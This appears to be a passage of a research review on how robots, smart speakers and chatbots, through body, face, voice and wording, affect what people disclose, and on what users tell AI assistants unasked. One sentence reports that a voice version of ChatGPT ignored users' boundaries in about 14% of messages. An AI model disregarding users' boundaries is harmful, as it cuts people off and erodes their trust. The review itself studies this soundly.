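To find out whether embodiment changes what people talk about, researchers have to let people choose what to say. *Japanese Young Women Did not Discriminate between Robots and Humans as Listeners* (2020) reports an experiment in which 36 young adults briefly met a woman, a lifelike female android and a humanoid robot about 30 centimetres tall. They then went to another room and said which of the three would be easiest to tell about each of 45 topics. Men picked the woman more often than women did, and women picked each of the two robots more often than men did.

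These were choices about imaginary conversations, and participants could not answer "none of them". When they actually talked, the researchers assigned the topics and measured only how much they said. Women said about the same amount to all three listeners. Men said less to the android than to the woman or the small robot. People found the android the most intimidating (1.17 on a scale from 0 to 3, against 0.39 for the small robot and 0.31 for the woman), and the men who felt more intimidated said less. This is hard to fit to a simple gradient, since men said less to the more lifelike machine than to the toy-sized one. But the android was also female, so the results may have more to do with how men talk to women than with robots.

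An earlier experiment by the same group found that people preferred robots to a human listener for negative topics. Similarly, according to *Better Data from AI Users*, Pickard, Roster and Chen reported in 2016 that people preferred an on-screen avatar as interviewer for more sensitive topics and a human for less sensitive ones. If people act on such preferences, the partner affects which subjects come up, and experiments that assign the questions will not detect this. The person who drinks wine to get to sleep might bring it up with a speaker in the kitchen but never with a nurse.

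*Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (Markelius, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a proper test. In the study, 31 disabled students at Cambridge each chose a personal challenge and talked it through with a Pepper robot and with an Amazon Echo Dot. Both machines ran the same program, which combined scripted questions with replies from GPT-4, and each student also answered the same questions on a form. The students found the robot more understanding than the speaker, and the type of machine also affected how they saw its privacy. The published findings cover how students rated the machines, but not what they told them. If the shared data include the transcripts, someone could check whether students brought more sensitive problems to one machine than to the other.

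To settle the question, a study would randomly assign each person to a human, a robot or a smart speaker, and have that partner say only something like "Tell me about something that has been on your mind." Each person should meet only one partner, because having already told the robot something personal could change what they tell the speaker. The human should be a stranger rather than the experimenter, the robot and the speaker should share a voice, and all participants should be told the same thing about who will listen to the recording.

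People who don't know which partner was listening would then rate how sensitive each subject is, and separately how much fact and how much feeling the speaker revealed. The researchers would decide in advance what difference is too small to matter. They would also need many more participants than the Glasgow experiments had. If 20% of people raised a sensitive subject with one partner and 30% with another, an experiment would need about 290 people per partner to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

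Even a study of that size might miss a difference between a robot and a speaker if it stopped after one conversation, because people tell a robot more over repeated meetings.

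## Robots over repeated sessions, and robots that touch

The Glasgow experiments recorded what people say to a robot within minutes of meeting it, which may differ from what they say once they know it. A new robot is exciting, so people might talk to it more than they would a month later. But people also confide more as trust grows. If Altman and Taylor's layers also describe relationships with machines, people should share the most private things only after several meetings.

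Robot researchers have mostly worried about novelty. *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships* (Laban, Kappas and colleagues, 2023) describes studies in which people expected a lot of a robot, were disappointed and came to see it as less social. Even Roomba owners used the vacuum cleaner less once it was familiar. Heyselaar's novelty explanation for the failed politeness replication would predict a similar decline in disclosure. If that prediction is right, a single session overstates disclosure to a robot more than to a chatbot, because few people have ever talked to a robot.

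Researchers disagree on what counts as a long-term study. According to *The impact of encouraging utterances*, which reports a six-week study of older adults, some require five sessions and others accept three sessions on consecutive days. Two weeks of daily sessions meets both definitions, but it is a short time for people to get to know each other.

### Two weeks of therapy exercises

In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025) had 26 students do daily cognitive behavioural therapy exercises at home, fourteen with a small robot and twelve with a chatbot. This therapy teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In some exercises, students identified a distorted thought and practised a healthier one, and in others they worked out how to manage stress. GPT-3.5 led the exercises for both groups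 through a web application.

The robot, Blossom, had a grey crocheted cover and read the model's messages aloud. Its head turned from side to side as it spoke and moved slowly up and down while it waited, as if breathing. Students had to do the exercises for eight days and could continue for another seven. Kian and colleagues excluded applicants whose questionnaire scores indicated depression. They gave each participant a $150 gift card.

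Four trained undergraduates coded every reply a student gave. They rated each reply high or low on descriptive intimacy (facts about oneself) and on evaluative intimacy (opinions, judgements and emotions), and recorded whether the student was actively engaged or passive. The table gives the average share of replies on each student's first and last days.

| Share of replies | Robot, first day | Robot, last day | Chatbot, first day | Chatbot, last day |
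|---|---|---|---|---|
| High evaluative intimacy | 27% | 42% | 20% | 12% |
| Active engagement | 84% | 90% | 79% | 69% |

Both measures rose in the robot group and fell in the chatbot group, and this divergence was statistically significant. The groups did not diverge reliably over time in their disclosure of facts. Averaged over the two days, 29% of replies to the robot were high in descriptive intimacy, against 21% of replies to the chatbot, but that gap could be due to chance.

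On the first day, the robot seemed to make little difference. Its seven-point lead in evaluative intimacy was well within the margin of error, and the median student was more forthcoming with the chatbot (26% against 22%). This is consistent with the Glasgow finding that people said about as much to a robot as to a smart speaker. By the last day the robot's lead was 30 points, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way, based on the spread that Kian and colleagues report.

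### More feeling, much the same facts

Suppose the person who drinks wine to get to sleep did these exercises with Blossom. On the first evening they might mention two glasses a night. Two weeks later they might add that they dread bedtime, despise themselves for drinking and fear ending up like their father. A count of personal data like the one Zhan and colleagues used would hardly change, because the robot's operator would have few new facts. But the operator would know much more about what frightens this person, which would help anyone who wanted to influence them.

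If the result holds up, a privacy check that lists only the facts people share would miss most of the extra disclosure a robot's body prompts. Designers of home robots would need to consider who can read the emotional parts of a conversation, even if the robot never asks for a name or a diagnosis. The effect also took time to appear, so a check based on one session could miss it.

The body may still affect the disclosure of facts. The eight-point gap ran in the same direction as the gap for feelings, and 26 people are too few to rule out a real difference of that size. Kian and colleagues take the contrast as support for their hypothesis that the exercises affect evaluative intimacy more than descriptive intimacy. But one result can be statistically significant and another not without the two being reliably different. A direct test would compare the sizes of the two effects.

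The exercises may explain part of the result. They ask people for their thoughts and feelings, so a student who does them conscientiously will give replies high in evaluative intimacy. The robot may have made students more diligent rather than more trusting, which fits their rising engagement. In that case, a robot that reads out the weather and sets timers would not lead people to share more of their feelings, however long they lived with it.

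### What else came with the robot

The groups differed in other ways. Kian and colleagues describe a voice only for the robot, so the effect could come from hearing the messages rather than from the body. Members of the research team also helped set up the robots in students' homes, and these visits might have made students more committed to the study. Kian and colleagues also don't say whether they assigned students to the groups at random.

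The comparison of first and last days leaves out everything in between. Since the second week was optional, one student's last day could have been day 8 and another's day 15. With groups this small, a single unusually good or bad day also has a large effect on the result. Analyzing every session would show whether the change was steady and whether the robot group had begun to level off.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, which probably matters more for the chatbot group than for the robot group. The gap in evaluative intimacy widened by 23 points between the first and last days, and about a third of that came from a decline in the chatbot group. Students might not have withdrawn if the chatbot had written more interesting replies. The other two-thirds came from a rise in the robot group over two weeks, when the novelty should have been wearing off. Other studies have looked separately at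 the rise with robots and the decline with chatbots.

### Ten conversations with Pepper

Laban and colleagues found a similar rise in their 2023 study, with a different robot and a different measure. In the study, 39 British adults talked to the humanoid robot Pepper twice a week for five weeks. In each session, Pepper asked one question about the person's day or week and two about an everyday topic, such as money, friendships or mental health. It addressed people by the name they had given it and replied with stock phrases, such as expressions of sympathy. Laban chose these phrases by pressing buttons, but the participants did not know this until afterwards.

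Answers grew by about five words with each session. By Laban and colleagues' statistical model, they roughly doubled, from around 45 words in the first session to around 90 in the tenth. People also felt that they were disclosing more, and they rated Pepper higher on its ability to sense and feel. The order of the topics was random, so the increase can't be due to the questions becoming more personal. Half of the participants got questions about life during the Covid-19 pandemic, which made no difference to how much they said.

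Session number and the Covid framing together explained only about 4% of the variation in answer length, and much more came from differences in how talkative participants were. The measures also mostly covered how much people said rather than how intimate it was.

All of these conversations took place over Zoom, so the increase did not depend on having a robot in the room. Perhaps a humanlike figure on a screen is enough. But no participants talked to a text chatbot or an ordinary voice assistant for comparison, so people may just have become more comfortable with being interviewed, and repeated practice could also lengthen answers to a web form.

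In *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, Laban, Morrison and colleagues (2025) repeated the study with 34 people caring unpaid for a relative or friend. The carers' answers lengthened by about 2.8 seconds per session, compared with 2.1 in the first study. By the end, they were also more accepting of their role and blamed other people less. The rise in disclosure is more credible because it appeared in a second group, with much more on their minds. The replication can't show what caused the rise, though, because it again had no comparison group without a robot.

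### Losing interest in a chatbot

Croes and Antheunis, communication researchers at Tilburg University, studied 118 people who chatted with Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. Mitsuku, now called Kuki, was a scripted chatbot that had repeatedly won a prize for humanlike conversation. People enjoyed the first chat, but they felt little friendship toward the chatbot and soon found it predictable. According to van Zundert (2019), in *Interview on chatbots*, the researchers' explanation was that Mitsuku repeated itself, barely recalled earlier chats and sometimes gave replies that made no sense.

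Kian and colleagues cite this work to explain why students disclosed less to their chatbot over time. However, *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (2022), a later analysis of the Mitsuku transcripts, found no significant change in the amount or intimacy of people's self-disclosure over the seven chats. It covered 420 conversations by 60 of the participants, and about a quarter of what they wrote was self-disclosure. Mitsuku's own disclosures fell from 28% of its statements in the first chat to 20% in the last.

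People therefore went on telling Mitsuku things after they had stopped enjoying their conversations with it. The more questions it asked, the more they disclosed, but its own disclosures had no reliable effect on how often they did so. Zhan and colleagues' direct chatbots also drew more disclosure than their sympathetic ones, so asking questions seems to prompt disclosure even when people don't much like whoever is asking.

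Loss of interest may instead shorten conversations. In *Connect With Me*, a two-week study of daily chatbot use, the average conversation fell from about 18.5 minutes on the first day to 8.5 on the last, with most of the drop in the first three days. Ratings of the conversations' intensity did not change significantly. People might therefore tell a chatbot less each day while the tone of the conversation stays about the same.

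Some people do grow closer to a chatbot. *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* describes interviews with 25 users of the companion chatbot Replika over twelve weeks. Their relationships formed gradually, much as Altman and Taylor's theory predicts, though some began to confide much earlier than others. Replika's users presumably want a companion, whereas Croes and Antheunis told their participants when to chat and with which chatbot. In *Conversational, Longitudinal, Ecological Assessment (CLEA)*, an AI chat agent interviewed people about their health and kept drawing new information from them throughout a twelve-week study.

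The decline in Kian and colleagues' chatbot group therefore does not hold for chatbots in general. It may reflect an old model, a repetitive daily exercise or a few bored students. The robot's advantage would be smaller against a chatbot that people wanted to return to.

### A robot that hugs back

An animated character on a screen can speak, nod and look concerned, but it can't touch anyone. In *Robot reciprocation of hugs increases both interacting times and self-disclosures*, Shiomi, Nakata and colleagues cite earlier research finding that touch encourages people to disclose to one another. They tested whether touch from Moffuly, a two-metre teddy bear with motorised elbows, had the same effect. They first reported the experiment in 2017 and later extended it.

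Forty-eight Japanese adults took part, in three groups of sixteen. One group talked to the robot from 45 centimetres away without touching it. In the other two, Moffuly asked for a hug before the conversation. It kept its arms open with one of these groups. With the other, it closed its arms around the person and patted their back from time to time as they talked. A hidden operator chose its lines, following the same rules for everyone. Moffuly introduced itself, joked that it ate electricity rather than honey, and invited people to tell it whatever was on their minds.

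Everyone had to stay for ten minutes and could then continue for up to ten more. People the robot hugged back stayed significantly longer than either of the other groups, and a larger proportion of their conversation was about themselves. Hugging a robot that didn't hug back made no difference compared with not touching it. The effect therefore came from being hugged, rather than from the request or the feel of the fur.

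In the first ten minutes, however, the proportion of self-disclosure did not differ significantly between the groups. Most of the extra disclosure came in the optional time, so the hug may have led people to talk about themselves more by keeping them there longer. One man, who evidently stayed for the hug, asked Moffuly to hold him from behind, closed his eyes and said nothing until the session ended.

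People also confided fairly mild things. The coder counted any private topic as self-disclosure, including hobbies, and the most common subjects were family, holidays, school and work. One person described an annual cycling trip with friends. A few talked about hardships, such as failing an entrance exam or struggling to bring up children. Shiomi and colleagues did not measure how intimate each topic was, so a hug might make people chat longer without making them more willing to admit to something sensitive, such as drinking.

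People in all three groups liked the robot about equally. That fits the theory of mindlessness, since the hug changed what people did without changing their stated opinion. But Shiomi and colleagues measured liking with a single question, so they could have missed a difference. The study also had no human hugger for comparison, so it didn't test the equality prediction. Everyone met Moffuly, a two-metre bear, only once, so the effect may have depended on the novelty of the hug, and nobody knows whether it would last over ten hugs.

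### What people raise with a robot and with a therapist

Laban's Pepper studies and the hugging experiment measured how much people said, not whether they would take the same troubles to a robot as to a therapist. Chiang and colleagues provide some evidence on this by comparing students' conversations with a robot to messages sent to online therapists. Their main result, that about 91% of the students' statements fitted one of the seven counselling themes, makes the two sound nearly interchangeable.

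The figure depends on what counted as fitting. For each theme, Chiang and colleagues calculated the average distance of its messages from the theme's centre. A student's statement fitted the nearest theme if it was no more than twice that distance from the centre, so almost any statement can fit a theme with widely scattered messages. Of the 508 statements that fitted, 472 landed in the most scattered theme, labelled as being about anxieties and self-perception. Nine landed in the theme about sex and intimacy, and none in the one about infidelity in marriage.

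Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method partly produced this concentration. They also ran the comparison the other way round, and only 28% of the messages to therapists fitted any theme from the students' conversations with the robot. Those themes included academic ambition, love of learning and friendship.

Reluctance to confide in a robot is only one possible reason. The people who wrote to therapists were mostly middle-aged and so more likely than the students to have a marriage to worry about, and two of the robot's three set questions in each session were about good experiences. Chiang and colleagues pooled each student's five sessions, so their results don't show whether students moved on to more private subjects as they got to know the robot.

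The comparison also differs in embodiment. The students sat in front of a robot that looked at them, while the people consulting therapists typed their questions on a website and dealt with the therapists only through text. If people keep affairs and sexual problems from anyone or anything in the room with them, that would produce the same results, even if the students had no more reservations about a robot than about a person.

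## Faces, voices and felt social presence on a screen

Most people type to an AI assistant they cannot see, much as they would with an online therapist. An assistant on a phone or laptop has no body, but it has a name, a way of writing, and sometimes a picture or a voice. These cues are weaker than those of a robot that turns its head, but a company can change them for millions of users at once, so even a small effect on disclosure would matter.

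Researchers often explain such effects by social presence, the feeling that somebody is there. On this account, a face or a friendly phrase gives users that feeling, which could lead them to disclose more, because people confide in others, or less, because others can judge them.

### The chain from cue to disclosure

Researchers test this kind of chain with mediation analysis. In this analysis, *a* is the cue's effect on felt presence, and *b* is the effect of felt presence on disclosure among people who saw the same version of the machine. The indirect effect, *a* × *b*, is the part of the cue's total effect on disclosure that works through presence. The rest is the direct effect.

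Suppose a clinic randomly gives half its patients a chatbot with a face and the other half the same chatbot without one. Afterwards, the patients rate how much they felt that somebody was there, on a scale from 1 to 7. Half of each group is sociable and half is reserved. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Patients (invented) | Felt presence | Words about their drinking |
|---|---|---|
| No face, reserved | 2.5 | 34 |
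| No face, sociable | 3.5 | 46 |
| Face, reserved | 3.5 | 38 |
| Face, sociable | 4.5 | 50 |

The face raises average presence from 3.0 to 4.0, so *a* = 1. Within each group, patients who rate presence one point higher write 12 more words, so *b* = 12, and the indirect effect is 1 × 12 = 12 words. But the face lengthens the average answer by only 4 words, from 40 to 44, so the direct effect is 4 − 12 = −8. An analyst who didn't know which patients were sociable would report that the face added 12 words by increasing presence and removed 8 in some other way, perhaps through embarrassment.

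Both conclusions would be wrong, because in this example presence has no effect on anyone. Sociable people feel more company and also write more, and the face adds four words to everybody's answer for a reason unrelated to presence. The estimate of *a* is sound because the experiment randomised who saw the face. It didn't randomise how much presence people felt, so *b* is only a correlation, and *a* × *b* is no more reliable than *b*.

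The clinic could measure sociability beforehand and adjust for it, but loneliness or a liking for computers could cause the same error. Disclosure could also increase felt presence, since people usually fill in the presence questionnaire after the conversation, and someone who has just confessed to something may feel more strongly that somebody was listening. A more convincing test would raise presence in several unrelated ways and check whether disclosure changes with it each time.

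### Pictures

Stock, Schlögl and Groth (2023), in *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?*, changed only the picture that represented a text chatbot. Sixty people saw a stylised photo of a woman, 66 saw a drawing of a robot and 52 saw a plain circle. Most were under 35 and had found the study through social networks. The chatbot asked them four open questions: what they liked doing with friends or family, what they disliked most about their looks, what scared them most, and why they loved a particular person. Stock and colleagues measured what people actually disclosed by counting the words in each answer and rating its depth on a twelve-item scale, which covered things like shame, guilt and admissions of failure.

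People who saw the woman's photo wrote more about their greatest fear, and in more depth, than people who saw the robot or the circle, although the researchers had predicted that the photo would draw the least disclosure. Answers to the other three questions did not differ reliably. This is thin evidence for a general effect, because comparing the photo with both alternatives on four questions and two measures takes sixteen tests. Only the difference in depth between answers to the woman and to the robot (p = 0.002) would survive a strict correction for that many tests.

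Sensitivity doesn't seem to explain the pattern either. People are probably at least as embarrassed about their looks as about their fears, yet the picture didn't change what they wrote about their looks.

One multiple-choice question asked how often people had offered a stranger their seat in the past year. Those who saw the woman claimed to have done so more often than those who saw the circle. The pictures were assigned at random, so the groups should have been about equally courteous, and people probably wanted to look good to the woman. If so, people who saw the photo gave fuller answers on one subject and more flattering answers on another. But Stock and colleagues report no such difference for giving money to homeless people, so this result could also be due to chance.

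Other experiments with pictures had different results. *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues* (Chen, Li and Ham, 2024), in its review of earlier work, reports that Lee and Lee found in 2023 that a more humanlike profile picture made people like a psychotherapy chatbot more but didn't make them disclose more. Pickard and Roster found in 2020 that people disclosed more to an agent with no face than to a person or an agent with a humanlike face. Stock and colleagues suggest that their result differs because their photo didn't move and people typed their answers in private, whereas people in most earlier studies spoke aloud under supervision. This is plausible, since the experiments in which a face made people more guarded mostly used faces that talked.

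### Appearance against wording

Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot's appearance with its conversational style. They recruited 336 people through a Chinese survey platform and excluded those who failed an attention check, rushed, or gave the same answer throughout, leaving 248. Participants watched a video of someone with insomnia asking a chatbot for help and imagined being that person. The chatbot appeared as either a cartoon human or a robot and wrote in either a humanlike or a mechanical style.

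The participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to disclose ten kinds of information, ranging from their taste in music to their health and their longest relationship. They did not talk to the chatbot or disclose anything, so the table shows only stated willingness.

| | Humanlike wording | Mechanical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon human | 5.36 | 4.05 |
| Robot | 5.08 | 4.47 |

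Wording made a difference of almost a full point, while appearance made no overall difference. The combination also mattered somewhat (p = 0.032), with willingness lowest when a human figure used mechanical language. Chen and colleagues think people expect human conversation from a human figure and are disappointed when they don't get it. This may be right, but the difference between the human and the robot was not significant for either style of wording on its own.

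The two scripts differed in how interested in helping the chatbot seemed, as well as in how human it sounded. When the user mentioned being upset, the humanlike chatbot asked about the problem and promised "targeted advice", while the mechanical one replied "Please enter a question." The person who drinks wine to get to sleep might well prefer the chatbot that seemed interested in helping, whether or not it seemed human.

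Chen and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, but the middle step was perceived security, the belief that personal information is safe with the chatbot, and they did not measure social presence. Humanlike wording raised perceived security from roughly 3.6 to 4.6, and the indirect effect on willingness was 0.281. They then used bootstrapping, drawing 5,000 random samples from their participants and recalculating *a* × *b* in each. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.194 to 0.373, a range that excludes zero.

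Bootstrapping shows how much the estimate would vary with a different set of participants, but it can't show that *b* is causal, because trusting people may both rate any chatbot as secure and be willing to tell it things. The effect of wording on perceived security is more reliable, and more worrying for privacy. Neither script mentioned how the company would store or use the information, so the chatbot seemed safer only because of how it talked.

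### Humanlike wording has less effect than it did

Designers can easily change a chatbot's wording, so it matters whether the effect of wording on social presence lasts. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) reports a near-replication of a 2019 experiment by Liebrecht and Van der Weegen on "conversational human voice", a humanlike writing style. Humanlike wording still increased social presence, which in turn improved people's opinion of the brand, but the effects were generally smaller than in 2019. The outcome was attitude to a brand, so the study gives no estimate of *b* for disclosure.

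It does give a reason to expect weaker effects through presence. If the clinic's face or phrasing raised presence by half a point instead of a whole one, the indirect effect would halve, even if presence did make people disclose. Heyselaar's explanation of the failed politeness replication, that people have become used to talking computers, would fit this decline, although this effect only shrank and the politeness effect disappeared.

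Friendly wording also doesn't suit every purpose. *Mind the Style* (2026) summarises research in which it increased social presence but seemed unsuitable to people for practical tasks. Chen and colleagues' review describes a 2022 study by Cox and Ooi in which a formal style may have encouraged people to disclose sensitive health information. A patient may prefer a formal tone from a chatbot that asks about alcohol.

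### Weighing benefit against risk

The theory of mindlessness implies that people respond to cues without thinking. Much research on privacy instead assumes that people weigh what they could gain by disclosing something against what they could lose, which researchers call the privacy calculus. It is one of the most popular explanations of disclosure, though it has also drawn much criticism, as Peng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking the Trade-Off*. For the person with the wine, the benefit might be advice on sleep, and the risk that an insurer finds out. A humanlike chatbot could affect the decision by making people trust it more or worry about privacy less.

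*Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) recorded what 222 people disclosed in an online experiment that varied how humanlike a chatbot seemed, whereas many studies of the privacy calculus ask people what they would disclose. The humanlike design could make people feel psychologically closer to the chatbot, but it could also trigger the "uncanny valley", unease at something almost but not quite human. People who worried more about privacy disclosed less, but trusting the chatbot did not necessarily lead people to disclose more.

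Chen and colleagues found that humanlike wording increased people's sense of security and their stated willingness to disclose. Zhang and Zhu conclude that actual sharing follows different mechanisms from intentions to share, which makes Chen and colleagues' result harder to rely on. Powers and colleagues found something similar in 2007, when people rated robots as more trustworthy than animated figures but told the robots less.

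Privacy concerns had a weaker effect on disclosure when the questions were highly sensitive, even though people have the most to lose then. Perhaps a very private question makes nearly everyone careful, so habitual worriers no longer stand out. Or people with a sensitive problem may want help badly enough to accept the risk. The person with the wine might refuse to give a chatbot their phone number but tell it about the drinking, because they need help only with the drinking.

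### Voice against text

A voice should increase social presence more than a picture does. Cohn and colleagues found that people considered a system more humanlike when they heard its replies as well as read them. In *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024), participants watched videos of a smart speaker or a humanoid robot with one of four voices. The voice seemed to influence their impressions more than the body did, but neither affected their trust. The experiment did not measure disclosure.

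The largest experiment to measure disclosure by voice and by text is a four-week trial of ChatGPT run by MIT's Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to type to ChatGPT, to speak to a version with a neutral, professional voice, or to speak to one with a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice, and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day. A language model then scored how much information about themselves and how many thoughts and feelings people disclosed in each conversation.

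People who typed to the chatbot disclosed more than people who spoke with either voice version, although they used it for less time (4.35 minutes a day, against 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one). If presence encouraged disclosure and simply increased from text to voice, the people who spoke should have disclosed more. Between the two voices, people disclosed more information and thoughts to the more expressive one, but no more feelings, even though its designers meant it to be emotionally engaging.

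Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private than speaking, since someone on a train can type about their drinking without the next passenger hearing. They could not test this because they did not record where people used the chatbot. They also suggest that people who read a reply can imagine whatever voice and personality they find most comfortable.

The three versions also differed in how they replied. The text group used ChatGPT's ordinary settings, while the researchers gave each voice version its own instructions. About 47% of text replies were empathetic, compared with 43% in the engaging voice and 29% in the neutral voice. About 14% of messages in the engaging voice ignored the user's boundaries, compared with 3% in text, and Fang and colleagues think a voice may have cut people off before they had worked out what to say. The trial therefore compares three products rather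 than three levels of presence. The analysis of disclosure was also exploratory, and all three versions ran on GPT-4o, which is now well behind current models.

A 2006 experiment on conversations between people separates being seen from feeling another person's presence. Bailenson, Yee and colleagues had pairs talk by video, by voice alone, or through an "emotibox", a shape on the screen whose colour and form changed with the speaker's facial expressions. People disclosed least over video but felt the least presence with the emotibox. Only video clearly reduced disclosure. Pairs using voice alone felt more presence than pairs using the emotibox but did not clearly disclose less, so disclosure did not simply fall as presence rose.

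Everyone in this experiment was talking to a person, who could judge them whatever was on the screen, yet Stock and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both cite it as though it concerned chatbots. It shows that showing your face to someone can make you more guarded than talking to them does, but a user typing to a chatbot that has a photo is not showing their face to anyone.

### Crediting the system with a mind

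Felt presence, the feeling of having company, differs from mind perception, which concerns what people think the system can do. Some people find a chatbot good company but are certain that it feels nothing. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes a study in which people rated ChatGPT higher on agency (planning and acting) than on experience (sensing and feeling). Both ratings rose after people saw three prompts and ChatGPT's replies.

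*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Shibuya, 2026) found that people who used AI partly because it isn't human were more likely to confide in it. This contradicts the prediction that, if people confide in whatever seems to have a mind, those who think of AI as a mere machine should tell it least. In a 2025 survey of 2,400 adults in Japan, one reason people could choose for using AI was that it isn't human, so they needn't worry about its opinion of them. Among respondents who did not think the AI reasoned like them, 40.7% of those who chose this reason had consulted it about something they couldn't tell other people, compared with 8.9% of those who didn't choose it. The figure was 52.5% among people who chose this reason and also thought the AI reasoned like them.

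The comparison is partly circular, since people who value not having to worry about the AI's opinion have presumably already told it something they might be judged for. Very few people gave that reason. Of the 289 who had told AI something they couldn't tell others, 220 had not chosen it, so most people who confided in AI did not say it attracted them because it isn't human.

People who thought the AI reasoned like them, but did not give its not being human as a reason, were about twice as likely to have confided in it as people who said neither (16.8% against 8.9%). This suggests that people may be more likely to confide in a system they think can reason, as long as they don't also think it can disapprove. In terms of mind perception, they may want a system that has agency but not experience.

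Interviews provide similar evidence. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) talked to 21 Americans who had at some point found a chatbot empathetic. Most thought that chatbots couldn't share their feelings or care about them. They still told chatbots more sensitive things than they otherwise would have, because the chatbots understood their situation in depth and were helpful. These are people's own accounts of why they disclosed. Because Cao and colleagues deliberately chose people who had found a chatbot empathetic, the interviews can't establish how common this is.

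In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) presented a chatbot either as a stranger or as something familiar over two sessions. Beliefs about the chatbot's emotional capacity made it easier for some people to disclose and discouraged others. One person who talked to a chatbot with no memory of earlier sessions said it felt like "just journaling with helpful prompts". *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025), a short paper on chatbots and voice assistants, cites Sundar and Kim's finding that people who regard machines as more secure and trustworthy than humans are more likely to disclose personal information to machines.

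People can also disclose more to a chatbot without changing their minds about what it is, as they did when Warren-Smith and colleagues introduced one as a human.

### Whether disclosure follows presence

Results from on-screen experiments are mixed on whether social presence increases disclosure. Humanlike wording made people more willing to disclose, and a woman's photo led them to write more about one fear. But people told more to a faceless agent than to one with a face, and more to ChatGPT by text than by voice.

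The sensitivity of the subject only partly explains why humanlike cues reduce disclosure in some studies but not others. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cues reduced disclosure in earlier studies because those studies concerned health and theirs did not. But their participants imagined having insomnia and rated their willingness to share health information. In the experiment by Stock and colleagues, the photo increased disclosure about fears, which are also a sensitive subject.

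The type of cue explains the results better than the sensitivity of the subject does. In 2015, Sah and Peng asked people to fill in a questionnaire on a health website with or without human images, and with or without humanlike language. According to Chen and colleagues' review, the images reduced disclosure by making people more conscious of how they appeared to others, while the language increased disclosure by making the site seem more sociable. All versions of the site covered the same subject, so its sensitivity can't account for the difference.

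A face may make people feel watched, while a well-phrased reply may make them feel understood, and a questionnaire about social presence could record both as the same feeling. If so, *b* would be negative for some cues and positive for others, and a single estimate would be nearly meaningless. Sensitivity would still matter, because being watched only inhibits people who have something to hide. On this view, the clinic would learn most about the person's drinking from a faceless chatbot that wrote attentive replies and let them type.

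To test this, researchers could randomly vary the face, the wording and the sensitivity of the questions. Before asking anything private, they could ask people separately how watched and how understood they felt. Stock and colleagues measured disclosure but not presence, and the near-replication measured presence but not disclosure. Until someone measures both with a live assistant, the claim that a face or voice changes what people tell it by making them feel that somebody is there will rest on a guess about *b*.

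## What people tell AI assistants unasked

In nearly all the experiments described so far, a machine asked questions and a person answered them. Moon's computer worked through a list of increasingly private questions, and Pepper asked three questions per session. People who open ChatGPT usually ask the first question themselves, and they describe themselves to get what they want.

Logs of real conversations show that people tell AI assistants a great deal, much of it while seeking advice. By contrast, the ordinary chatbots that Zhan and colleagues tested hardly asked anything, and people told them almost nothing. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 300 regular users. People treated ChatGPT as an adviser in about 48% of exchanges (a message and its reply) and as a companion in only 14%.

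### One question, with and without a history

Suppose someone who drinks wine to get to sleep types, "Are over-the-counter sleeping tablets safe?" The person has revealed almost nothing, so an assistant can answer only in general terms. It can say that most of these tablets are sedating antihistamines, which are meant for a few bad nights, and that nobody should combine them with alcohol.

Now suppose they type, "I'm 54 and I drink about a bottle of wine a night to get to sleep. I want to stop tonight and take a sleeping tablet instead. Is that safe?" A good answer would be very different, because someone who drinks that much every night may be physically dependent on alcohol, and stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal, with seizures in severe cases. They need to see a doctor about cutting down before considering tablets.

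In the longer message, the person reveals an age, a habit and a plan that the assistant didn't ask about. If they had written "a glass or two", as they might tell a nurse, the assistant could have missed the danger. Detail improves the answer only if it is true, so the person has a reason to be accurate that participants in most experiments lacked, but no such reason to give their name.

People seem to make roughly this distinction. Kelly, White and colleagues (2025), in *Tapping into Key Drivers*, asked 216 Australian ChatGPT users how likely they would be to upload health information in four imagined situations. They said they would be less likely to upload it if it identified them, or if it concerned their mental rather than physical health. The second result fits the concealment prediction, since mental illness carries more stigma.

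*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) also describes people trading personal details for useful answers. It draws on interviews with 19 chatbot users, nearly all of whom used ChatGPT. One man gave ChatGPT his medical results after it confirmed that it could explain them in detail, and called the exchange "a fair game". Another wanted financial advice but wouldn't reveal his income or mention his children, so he got a vague answer and gave up. Both were weighing privacy against a benefit they could see immediately, which is a form of the privacy calculus.

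Reciprocity can't explain the longer message about wine, because the person confides before the machine has written anything. The gradient prediction is also somewhat weaker here, since people have as much reason to be specific with a plain text box as with a robot. The concealment prediction still holds, at least in part. Zhang and colleagues interviewed a woman who gave ChatGPT a false weight when she asked for a diet plan, although her true weight would presumably have got her a better one. The equality prediction remains untested, because patients also give doctors details in return for treatment. A fair test would compare the assistant with a human adviser who answers by text.

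### What real conversations contain

How researchers obtain real conversations affects what those conversations contain. Besides their interviews, Zhang and colleagues read 200 conversations that people had shared through ShareGPT, a browser extension, in late 2022 and early 2023. They found personal details in 106 of them, but this doesn't show how common such details are, because they drew all 200 from conversations in which software had already detected some. One user pasted in emails about poor living conditions, which included the names and phone numbers of both the user and the staff member handling the complaint. Another asked for help with code that contained two phone numbers ChatGPT didn't need.

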